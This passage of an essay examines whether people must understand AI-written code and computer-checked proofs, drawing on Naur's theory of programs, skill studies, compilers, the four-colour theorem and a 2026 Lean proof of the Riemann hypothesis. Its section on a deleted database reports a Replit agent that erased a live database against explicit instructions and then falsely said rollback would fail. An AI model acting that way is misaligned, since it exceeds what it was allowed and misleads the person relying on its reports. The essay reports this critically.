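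Anthropic has therefore given part of the reading to Claude, which checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When the company tested this reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. This is useful, since skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs, but most would still have gone undetected.

Programmers may also be talking to each other less. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as people turned to agents, and one team stopped holding them. Naur thought newcomers could acquire a program's theory only by working closely with people who already had it. If he was right, asking an agent may solve the immediate problem but remove a chance for colleagues to pass on what they know.

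### A trial with 52 developers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers who use AI learn less about the code they produce. They recruited 52 people who had used the programming language Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once, such as continuing to work while waiting for data from a network.

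Half of the developers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The rest had to work without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and was told to work as fast as possible. The first task was to write a timer that printed a message every second while other functions ran. The second was to write a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Afterwards, all 52 developers took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested their understanding of Trio's main concepts and their ability to read code that used it and find errors.

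The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise about once in a hundred such trials. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. The developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

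The developers with AI were not significantly faster on average. However, all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. Some of the developers with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was clearly faster, partly because the others struggled with ordinary Python. Shen and Tamkin added Python hints for the main trial.

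They then watched recordings of the developers' screens and sorted 24 of those who had AI into six groups:

| How the developers used AI | Number | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find errors or check the code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
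| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Developers in the last three groups did about as well as those without AI, or better. The first and last groups both let AI write the code, and the last group's follow-up questions took only a few minutes. However, the groups were tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant. The two who asked the most searching questions may have been unusually curious or skilled, and might have scored well anyway.

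The trial measured what people remembered shortly after working for at most 35 minutes with a chat assistant that is now old. With today's agents, a developer doesn't need to copy the code across. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with such tools but did not test them. Anthropic supported the research and sells coding tools, so it had no obvious interest in finding a loss.

### Other evidence on skill

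Later studies also find signs of a loss, though with weaker methods. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who found the puzzles hard were probably more likely to ask for help, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

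*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those who had reached major international student contests. Among users who had reached these contests and had joined the site after AI tools became common, those whose practice had shifted more towards AI did better when AI was forbidden. The researchers suggest that these contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than avoid it. The users chose whether to practise with AI, so the records cannot show that AI caused either pattern.

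Some experiments have found no loss of skill. In 2023 Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. The children who could use an AI code generator completed more exercises, and they were no worse at changing code by hand.

A 2025 experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues comes closer to Naur's concern. Developers added a feature to a web application, some of them with AI. Other developers, nearly all professionals, then extended the results without AI. They took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not AI had helped write the code they started from. But none of them had the original programmers' theory of the code, so the experiment could not show whether the first developers understood their own work less well when AI had helped.

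Researchers cannot yet say how much AI use affects people's skills over years of ordinary work. The 2026 review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that records of how people use AI at work contain millions of observations but no measure of learning. The experiments that measure learning have had at most about a thousand participants.

### The deleted database

There is no good public record from 2025 or 2026 of a failure made worse because people did not understand AI-written code, and the best-known incident fits that description only in part. To show such a link, an incident report would have to include who wrote the faulty code, whether anyone had understood it and how much longer the repair took as a result. Companies seldom publish that much.

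In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was using an AI agent from the company Replit to build an application. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. Although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data, but Lemkin tried the function and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate live databases from those agents use during development.

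Someone who knew how the application stored its data would probably have tried the rollback at once. Lemkin relied on the agent to explain the system to him, and its explanation was wrong. But the deletion itself could be explained, the delay was short, and most of what is known about the case comes from Lemkin's own posts.

The other evidence is anecdotal. One employee told Anthropic about days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". The company does not say what broke or how long the repairs took.

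### Explanations on demand

Programmers who have not read a piece of code can ask a model to explain it, and models are often good at this. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers but very little other information. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that triggered the crash. It could then reproduce the crash reliably and confirm a fix. This took about two hours, when the company would normally expect two or three days. The engineer did not have to trust Claude's explanation, because anyone could check it by switching the option on and off.

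Questions about why code was designed a certain way are harder to check. If a banking program rounds interest in an odd way, a model can describe the rounding by analyzing the code. The reason for it may be a regulation, an old agreement with another bank or a mistake, and unless someone wrote it down, the model's answer is only a guess. A programmer who acts on a wrong guess may break something that no test covers.

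Agents also seem to repeat the error that Naur saw in the second group of compiler writers. *‘Serious questions’ on AI coding drift as agents miss firms’ own code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that unmanaged agents working on old systems used a firm's existing code less than 60 per cent of the time. The figure comes from DesignVerse, a software vendor, so it needs independent confirmation.

Naur had a deeper reason to think that machines could not acquire a program's theory. He argued that to change a program well, a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that nobody can reduce that kind of resemblance to rules. He compared it to recognising faces, tunes and the taste of wine. Neural networks now recognise faces and tunes without anyone having written the rules, so his argument no longer rules out a model acquiring the theory. But a company where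 only a model has the theory would still depend on that model for every explanation, as Lemkin did.

### Tests and specifications

Another reply is that nobody needs to read code that passes thorough tests, but engineers at Google who had such tests did not rely on them alone. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes how they left a model running for 11 hours to speed up a program of about 205,000 lines. The program had nearly 17,000 automatic tests, or about one for every 12 lines. The model's changes cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40 per cent. The engineers reviewed six of its optimisations, released two and rejected four.

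Tests cover only a tiny fraction of what a program might have to handle. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. Tests also check only what a program does, so they cannot show whether a change fits its design. Naur pointed out that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all give the right behaviour, but that some of these fit the program's design while others will make every later change harder.

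A formal specification states in mathematical language what a program must do, and it can cover every input. A computer can then check a proof that the code meets the specification. In 2009 a team in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The project took roughly 20 person-years, though AI should greatly reduce the work such proofs require.

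Somebody still has to get the specification right. Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

A proof that a program is correct can leave out a fact about the machine. Programmers had used a standard method of searching sorted lists for decades, and a well-known textbook had proved it correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch of Google reported that many versions of it, including the one in the Java language's standard library, failed on lists of more than about a billion items. The method adds two positions and divides by two, and with very long lists the sum was too large for the computer's number format. The textbook proof did not account for that limit, and for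 years hardly anyone had lists long enough to reach it.

If a program has a good specification, people can study that instead of the code. This helps if the specification is easier to understand, for instance because it is much shorter. But for a large business system, most of the work is finding out what the program should do in thousands of particular situations, and the people who know this have what Naur called the theory.

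### The comparison with compilers

Programmers already run a great deal of code that nobody reads, because compilers write it. If a programmer writes

total = price * 8

the compiler may produce an instruction that moves the binary digits of the price three places to the left, which multiplies it by 2³. Few programmers know or care. In the 1950s many doubted that a compiler could match the machine code they wrote by hand, but they were wrong, and hardly anyone now regrets that people stopped reading it. Some programmers expect AI to be the next step, with English as the new programming language.

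The comparison with compilers fails first because a request to an AI agent is less precise than source code. A programming language defines what "price * 8" means, so people can tell whether the compiler translated it correctly. Suppose a manager asks an AI agent to let customers cancel their orders. The request does not specify whether they can cancel after the goods have left the warehouse, who pays the postage, or whether a used discount code becomes valid again. If each question has two possible answers, these three allow eight different programs, and ten would allow 1,024. All of them fit the request, and the manager may not learn which one the agent chose until a customer complains.

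There is also stronger evidence for trusting compilers than for trusting AI agents. Millions of people use the same few compilers, so each has a long record, and fixing a bug in one helps all its users. An agent writes a new program each time, and even the same request can produce different code. Its success on other programs is therefore much weaker evidence that a new one works.

Programmers who use a compiler keep the source code they give it. To change the program, they edit the source code and compile it again, so the source code remains a full description of what the program should do. Teams that use AI agents usually keep the generated code and ask for changes to it, while their original requests get lost in old conversations. This is like throwing away the source code and patching the machine code. A team could avoid this by keeping a detailed specification and having AI regenerate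 the program whenever the specification changed. The team would then have to maintain the specification as carefully as a program, and at least one person would have to understand it.

Compilers have bugs too. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers by feeding them random programs. They could recognise a bug because the definition of C fixed the right output for each program, so correct compilers had to agree. This method doesn't work for an agent given vague requests, because two programs that behave differently may both be acceptable.

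Compilers cause the most surprise where their specification leaves behaviour undefined. The definition of C does not define what happens if a program uses a pointer, the address of some data, that points nowhere. In 2009, part of the Linux operating system used a pointer before checking that it was valid. The compiler's rules allowed it to assume that any pointer already in use was valid, so it deleted the check as unnecessary. This left a security hole, even though the check was still in the source code. The programmers had to learn what the compiler had done before they could understand the fault. A one-line request to an AI agent likewise leaves nearly all of the program's behaviour unspecified.

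## The four-colour theorem: convinced without seeing why

A proof covers every case, unlike tests, which can cover only some of the inputs a program may meet. Mathematicians also used to expect that a competent reader could see from a proof why the result was true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem with a computer, but nobody could read all the steps. Fifty years later, mathematicians are certain that the theorem is true but still have no simple explanation of why.

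### Kempe's plan

The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that meet only at a corner do not count as neighbours. If they did, a pie cut into five slices would need five colours, because all the slices meet at the centre. According to Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*, Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852 that four colours were enough for the counties of England.

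Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, published a proof in 1879, and 11 years passed before Percy Heawood found the mistake. The correct proofs still follow Kempe's plan, which Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, sets out. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. Suppose that some of these maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Kempe tried to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist:

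1. Euler's formula says that N − E + F = 2, where N is the number of corners, E the number of borders and F the number of countries, including the area outside the map. Each border has two ends and three borders meet at each corner, so 3N = 2E.
2. Together these give 2E = 6F − 12. Each border is a side of two countries, so the average country has 6 − 12/F sides, slightly fewer than six. A football with 12 pentagons and 20 hexagons has 180 sides in all, which is 6 × 32 − 12.
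3. Some country therefore has five sides or fewer. Erase one or two of its borders, so that it merges with its neighbours. The new map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it.
4. Put the borders back. If the country has three sides, its neighbours use at most three colours and leave one free. If it has four, merging it with two opposite neighbours has given those two the same colour, so again one is free.
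5. If it has five sides, its neighbours may use all four colours. Kempe tried to free one by swapping two colours, such as red and blue, throughout a connected group of red and blue countries.

One such swap always leaves a valid colouring. Kempe sometimes needed two, and the first could spoil the second.

### The proof of 1976

Appel and Haken replaced the single five-sided country with larger groups of countries, called configurations. They proved that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one configuration from a long list, and that it could not contain any of them, so there is no counterexample.

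The computer did the work for the second statement. For each configuration, it considered the ring of countries around it and every way to colour that ring. It then tested whether each colouring extended to the countries inside, either directly or after some of Kempe's swaps. If all of them did, a four-colouring of the rest of the map would always lead to a four-colouring of the whole. (For some configurations, the computer could use a weaker test, which covered only the ring colourings that arise when a smaller group takes the configuration's place.)

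George Birkhoff had found the first useful configuration in 1913, a group of four pentagons inside a ring of six countries. If colourings that differ only in the names of the colours count as one, a ring of six has 31 colourings, few enough to check by hand. A ring of 14 has 199,291. A configuration with a ring that size takes about 20 million cases, because the computer must also consider how the groups of swappable countries connect, according to Gonthier's *Formal Proof* (2008).

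Appel and Haken used a method called discharging to prove that the list was unavoidable. They gave each country a charge of 6 minus its number of sides, so a pentagon gets 1, a hexagon 0 and a seven-sided country −1. The charges in the whole map add up to 12. They then moved charge between neighbours by fixed rules. The total was still 12, so at least one country had to end with a positive charge, and they worked out what its surroundings could look like.

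People can work through a small example without a computer. In a map where every country has at least five sides, each country starts with a value of 6 minus its number of sides, and these values add up to 12. Each pentagon then gives a fifth of a unit to each of its neighbours. If no pentagon touched another pentagon or a hexagon, every pentagon and hexagon would end with 0. A seven-sided country would start at −1 and touch at most three pentagons, because a fourth would have to touch one of the others. It would end at −2/5 or lower, and countries with more sides would end lower still. The total would be zero or less, but it has to be 12, so some pentagon must touch a pentagon or a hexagon.

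Appel and Haken needed 487 rules, and they checked about 10,000 cases by hand. The computer ran for more than 1,200 hours. Published counts of their configurations range from 1,478 to 1,936, partly because they later removed unnecessary ones. *Four and More Colors of Mathematics* (2023) mentions 450 pages of microfiche. *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a blog post by a computer scientist who was at Yale when Haken spoke there, recalls that Haken treated the proof like an engineering project, with a safety margin. Readers found errors in the part done by hand, and Appel and Haken published a corrected version in 1989.

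### Tymoczko's argument

Many mathematicians disliked the proof. According to *Four Color Map Problem* (2000), an article in a Canadian teachers' journal, some said they had seen only a program and the results of an "experiment". In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko turned this complaint into an argument. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a competent person can read through it and check it unaided. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) explains that Ludwig Wittgenstein had made surveyability central to his account of proof.

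No one had read through and checked the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Mathematicians accepted it because they believed the program was right and the machine had run it properly. Experience could show either belief to be false, as it can in physics. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem must accept that mathematical knowledge can rest partly on experiment.

Tymoczko also imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician called Simon. People check Simon's proofs and find them correct, until Simon announces results too hard for anyone to check. Mathematicians get used to citing "Simon says" as a reason. He thought citing a computer was the same kind of appeal to authority, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable. In 2026 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but, unlike Simon, they produced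 a proof that a computer could check.

Several philosophers replied in 1980. Paul Teller argued that people need to survey a proof to find out whether it is correct, but that a correct proof is a proof whether or not anyone can survey it. On this view, a computer is a new way of checking proofs and does not change what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that older proofs depend on experience too, because any proof that includes a calculation relies on the belief that whoever did the calculation made no mistake. E. R. Swart added that people make more mistakes than computers when checking thousands of similar cases.

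These replies are persuasive about the kind of knowledge involved. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, note that papers in some fields often exceed a hundred pages and that referees do not always check them line by line. Mathematicians who cite such papers also rely on evidence that other people were careful. The four-colour proof differs mainly in scale. Gonthier writes that it covered literally a billion cases. A person checking one case a minute would need about 1,900 years, so the proof is opaque because people lack the time to check it, as with the long simulations that Humphreys studied.

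But the replies do not remove a practical risk that Tymoczko identified. When many people check a proof, they tend to make different mistakes and can correct one another. A program that contains an error will repeat it every time it runs, so getting the same answer again is weak evidence that the answer is right.

### A shorter proof and a formal one

In 1993 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas set out to convince themselves that the theorem was true. In *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996), they say that they tried to read Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up. They would have had to type in descriptions of 1,478 configurations, and that was not even the most controversial part. Instead they spent a year making their own proof, which they published in full in 1997. It used 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. Two independent programs tested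 the configurations, and the test took about three hours on a workstation of the time. The argument that the list of configurations was unavoidable ran to about 13,000 lines. A person could check any one line, but the group admitted that nobody could really check them all.

They also conceded that they had not proved the compiler correct or the hardware infallible. But they argued that different machines were far less likely to all make the same error than a person was to make a mistake while checking so many cases.

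A draft *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had already suggested a better remedy. It said that the proof needed more use of computers, not less, and that a computer should check a proof that the program itself was correct. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research finished such a proof in 2005, using a checker called Coq. It works in much the same way as Lean, a programming language and checker that many mathematicians now use:

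1. Someone writes the definitions and the theorem in a language in which every expression has exactly one meaning.
2. A person or a program writes out the proof in that language.
3. A small part of the checker, called the kernel, compares every step with a fixed list of rules. One rule allows it to conclude B from "A" and "A implies B".
4. If every step fits a rule, the kernel accepts the proof. If a single step does not, the kernel rejects it.

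The kernel checks a proof the same way however it was found. A faulty search program may waste time by proposing invalid steps, but a sound kernel will reject them.

Coq also allows calculation as a step in a proof. It can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4 by working out the left side. Gonthier wrote a program to test configurations and then proved that it returns "true" only for configurations that no smallest counterexample can contain. Coq could then run the program and treat a check of 20 million cases as a single step.

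Gonthier's proof still depends on Coq, a compiler, an operating system and a processor, but none of them is specific to the four-colour theorem, and people have tested all of them on many other jobs. Coq can also write out a record of the logical steps for a different program to check.

The kernel cannot check whether the theorem it has verified is the one people had in mind. Gonthier began in 2000 by proving that part of the 1997 code was correct, but then had to ask whether his specification of the code was right. To settle this, he formalised the whole theorem. A sceptical reader still has to study the 200 or so lines that define the real numbers, maps, neighbours and corners, but not the other 60,000 or so. If those 200 lines had accidentally defined "map" so that nothing counted as one, Coq would have accepted the theorem even though it applied to nothing. Some conventions can also mislead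 a reader. In Lean's standard library, for example, 1 divided by 0 is 0 because the system requires every division to have a value.

### Oranges and the Kepler conjecture

The proof of the Kepler conjecture shows why a journal might need a formal check. In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, having worked out part of it with his student Samuel Ferguson. It consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. The journal published the text in 2005.

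Hales had meanwhile started a project to produce a formal proof, and he and 21 collaborators completed it in 2014. The work uncovered errors in the original text, which Hales corrected. Checking nearly a thousand inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The main checker, HOL Light, has a kernel of about 400 lines, so an expert can read the code that everything else depends on.

The statement it checked is short too. Suppose the balls have radius 1, so that their centres are at least 2 apart. For every such arrangement there is a number c such that, for every r of 1 or more,

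number of centres within a distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + c × r²

A sphere of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing both sides by r³ turns the left side into roughly the share of the sphere that the balls fill, and the right side into π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r approaches zero, leaving π/√18, or about 0.7405. Someone who understands this line and the definition of the arrangement knows what the computer established. The collaborators used a second checker, Isabelle, for one part of the proof, so people also had to make sure that the statement connecting the two parts meant the same in both systems.

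Hales reorganised his argument so that it could be formally checked, and the new version is clearer. The check itself removed the referees' remaining doubt, but it did not give anyone a short reason why the greengrocers' stack is best.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

William Thurston, who had won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians' job is to help people understand mathematics, rather than to produce theorems. He thought the dispute over the four-colour proof arose because people who already knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand why, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct.

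Thurston had learned from experience that a field can shrink when mathematicians prove theorems faster than they explain them. In the 1970s he proved so many results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians thought he was about to finish the field and soon left it. He had written his proofs for experts, and few newcomers could learn his way of thinking from them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the background and leaving problems for others, and that field grew.

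In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. He thought they would lose something by using it because, in Enayat's summary, a proof also contains methods, distinctions and connections to other problems, which a bare verdict lacks.

The four-colour proof gives people more to understand than that, because people designed its plan. Rao notes in *Little history of Four-Color Theorem proofs* that discharging is now a common tool in the study of planar graphs. Gonthier also found some new mathematics while formalising the proof, including what he believed was a new definition of when a map is flat. Having to spell out every step forced him to look for simplifications.

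### Fifty years of looking for a reason

People can fully explain some closely related theorems. On the surface of a ring doughnut, Euler's formula becomes N − E + F = 0, and the average number of sides is exactly six, so some country has at most six sides. We can merge that country with a neighbour, colour the smaller map with seven colours and put the border back. The country's neighbours use at most six colours, which leaves a seventh for the country itself. Seven colours are thus enough for any map on a doughnut, and some maps need all seven because they contain seven countries that all touch one another.

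The same argument shows that six colours are enough on a flat map, and one of Kempe's swaps reduces this to five. A student can learn these proofs in an afternoon and use them to predict what will happen on other surfaces. Nobody has a comparable argument for four colours. A person can remember the plan of the proof, but the plan works only because every configuration on a long list passes its test, and the list shows no simple reason why they all pass.

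Later proofs have not shortened the casework much. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses only the simplest test for configurations, but it has 2,822 of them and needs more computing than the 1997 proof. The latest proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), has more than 8,200. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues designed it to give a faster way to colour maps. Earlier proofs guarantee only one place at a time where a computer can simplify a map. The new one guarantees many that do not touch, even in "flat" areas where every country has six neighbours, so a computer can simplify them all in the same round.

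For a map with n countries, the number of steps now grows in proportion to n log n instead of n². With a million countries, n² is about 50,000 times as large as n log₂ n, though the actual speedup depends on how long each step takes. The researchers also hope to use the flat areas to prove theorems about other surfaces. People have therefore learned more about maps from the proof, even though it has more casework than ever.

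Inoue and colleagues say that no human needs to look at the configurations in this proof. They expect readers to study the program instead, because its code is easier to understand. The computer has to consider more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods (about 10^30), which it sorts into few enough groups to check in a couple of hours on a machine with 256 cores. The team did not produce a formal proof, partly because the computation is so large.

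Cook (2026) finds in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that no proof yet lets a reader see why four colours are enough. Carsten Thomassen, who worked on a new proof, would still like one that doesn't use a computer. "I will never stop thinking about that," he told Quanta Magazine (*The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, 2026). Fifty years without such a proof is only weak evidence that no short one exists, because the theorem itself went unproved for 124 years.

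### Gödel's speed-up theorem

Some provable statements certainly have no short proof in a given formal system. Kurt Gödel announced a theorem about this in 1936, and a single example conveys the idea. Let S be a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Using a technique that Gödel had invented, one can write a statement G in the language of S that means

"G has no proof in S with fewer than 10^100 symbols."

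If G did have such a short proof, S could verify it and so prove that G is false. S would then have proved both G and its opposite, which a consistent system cannot do, so G is true. S can also prove G, by checking each of the finitely many strings with fewer than 10^100 symbols and confirming that none is a proof of G. But since G is true, every proof of it in S has at least 10^100 symbols. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write one down.

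Yet the last paragraph proved G in a few sentences, because it assumed that S is consistent, which S itself cannot prove. Gödel showed that, in general, moving to a stronger system makes some proofs enormously shorter. For any computable function f, such as f(n) = 2^n, there are infinitely many statements whose shortest proof has some length n in the stronger system but is longer than f(n) in the weaker one.

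The theorem shows that, in a given system, some true statements have only proofs that are too long for any person to read. It does not show that the four-colour theorem is one of these statements, and a statement with only huge proofs in one system may have a short proof in another.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff showed that someone can prove a claim while revealing only that it is true. They called this a zero-knowledge proof. A year later Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a version based on colouring.

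Suppose Alice and Bob both have a diagram of points, with 100 lines joining some of the pairs. Alice says she can colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Such a colouring may not exist, and it can be very hard to find. Alice wants to convince Bob that she has one without showing it to him. They repeat this round:

1. Alice shuffles her three colours at random. For example, she may turn all the red points blue, the blue ones green and the green ones red.
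2. She writes the colour of each point on a slip of paper and locks each slip in its own box.
3. Bob picks one of the 100 lines at random.
4. Alice unlocks the two boxes at its ends, and Bob checks that the colours differ.

If Alice has no valid colouring, then at least one line will fail the check, however she fills the boxes. Bob picks that line with a probability of at least 1/100, so she survives a round with a probability of at most 0.99. Her chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is at most

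0.99^1000 ≈ 0.000043

or about 0.004 per cent. After 2,000 rounds it is less than one in 500 million.

Bob learns nothing about the colouring. In each round he sees two different colours, and because Alice has shuffled them, all six ordered pairs are equally likely, so he could have produced the same results himself by drawing pairs at random. He cannot combine what he sees in different rounds, because Alice reshuffles the colours before each one. Over the internet, encryption replaces the boxes, so the method is only as secure as the encryption.

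The method also works for mathematical proofs. A computer can translate the question of whether a theorem has a formal proof of a given length into whether a certain diagram has a three-colouring. Anyone who knows a proof can turn it into a colouring. Alice could therefore leave Bob almost certain that she had proved a theorem without giving him any more idea of why it was true.

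## The AI proofs of 2026: verified first, understood later

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, published a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no accompanying paper. Within about a day, other people had confirmed that it was correct, but they could not explain why the hypothesis was true.

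### What the hypothesis states

The zeta function, ζ, begins as a sum. For any number s greater than 1,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler noticed that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − p^−s), one for each prime p, gives the same number (Dunn, 2026, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*). Facts about ζ are therefore also facts about the primes. Mathematicians later extended ζ to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and so fill a plane. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann suggested that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, ζ equals zero only at points whose real part is ½.

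The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. A function called li(x) estimates the number of primes up to x, and the hypothesis implies that for every x from 2,657 upwards

|number of primes up to x − li(x)| < √x × ln x / (8π)

For x = 10^12 the estimate is about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula allows an error of about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,263.

By 2021 computers had confirmed that more than 12 trillion zeros lie where Riemann expected. Mathematicians did not accept this as proof, because a pattern can hold across a very wide tested range and still fail. For every x that anyone has tried, li(x) is larger than the number of primes up to x. Yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often, and the first reversal anyone has located is near 10^316.

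### Certified within a day

Alpöge released 175,187 files with a four-page announcement. Someone who read one line of the code every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to finish. Alpöge had also generated a written version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he thought it unfit to publish. He said Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics the argument uses.

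The code also proves the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to ζ and give information about the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, where each number is 4 more than the last.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began checking the files the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged these results for 20 November:

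| Finished (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Run every file through Lean's kernel again | Accepted |
| 19:05 | Check the whole proof with nanoda, a separately written kernel | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Check it with con-leche, another separate kernel | Accepted after about 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Compare the theorems with the official statements | All five match |
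| About 21:55 | Check every file with lean4lean, a further kernel | Accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher time limit |

On the afternoon of 21 November, the developers of Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" in the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

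On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a claimed proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. It was 940 pages long, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the whole argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself. People could read Masullo's proof but could not easily tell whether it worked, whereas they could check Alpöge's but had trouble understanding it.

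### What the checks covered

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI has written. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all of them:

1. *Does the formal statement mean what people think it means?* The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and in number theory had examined it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same result.
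3. *Does it prove that statement?* Two programs compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file that used only Mathlib. This would have exposed code that quietly redefined the zeta function to make the theorem easy.
4. *Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?* Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an export of the proof as plain data, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

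Mathlib's statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. It excludes 1 because the sum has no total there, and Lean assigns ζ(1) a value by convention, as it does with 1 divided by 0. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement more than a year before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), an interactive map of the code, notes that two files contain everything Alpöge claims and the other 175,185 contain the proof. A sceptic who trusts the checkers has to study only those two files and the Mathlib definitions they use.

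Sutherland also confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets an author declare new axioms, so a proof that assumed something equivalent to the hypothesis would compile without errors.

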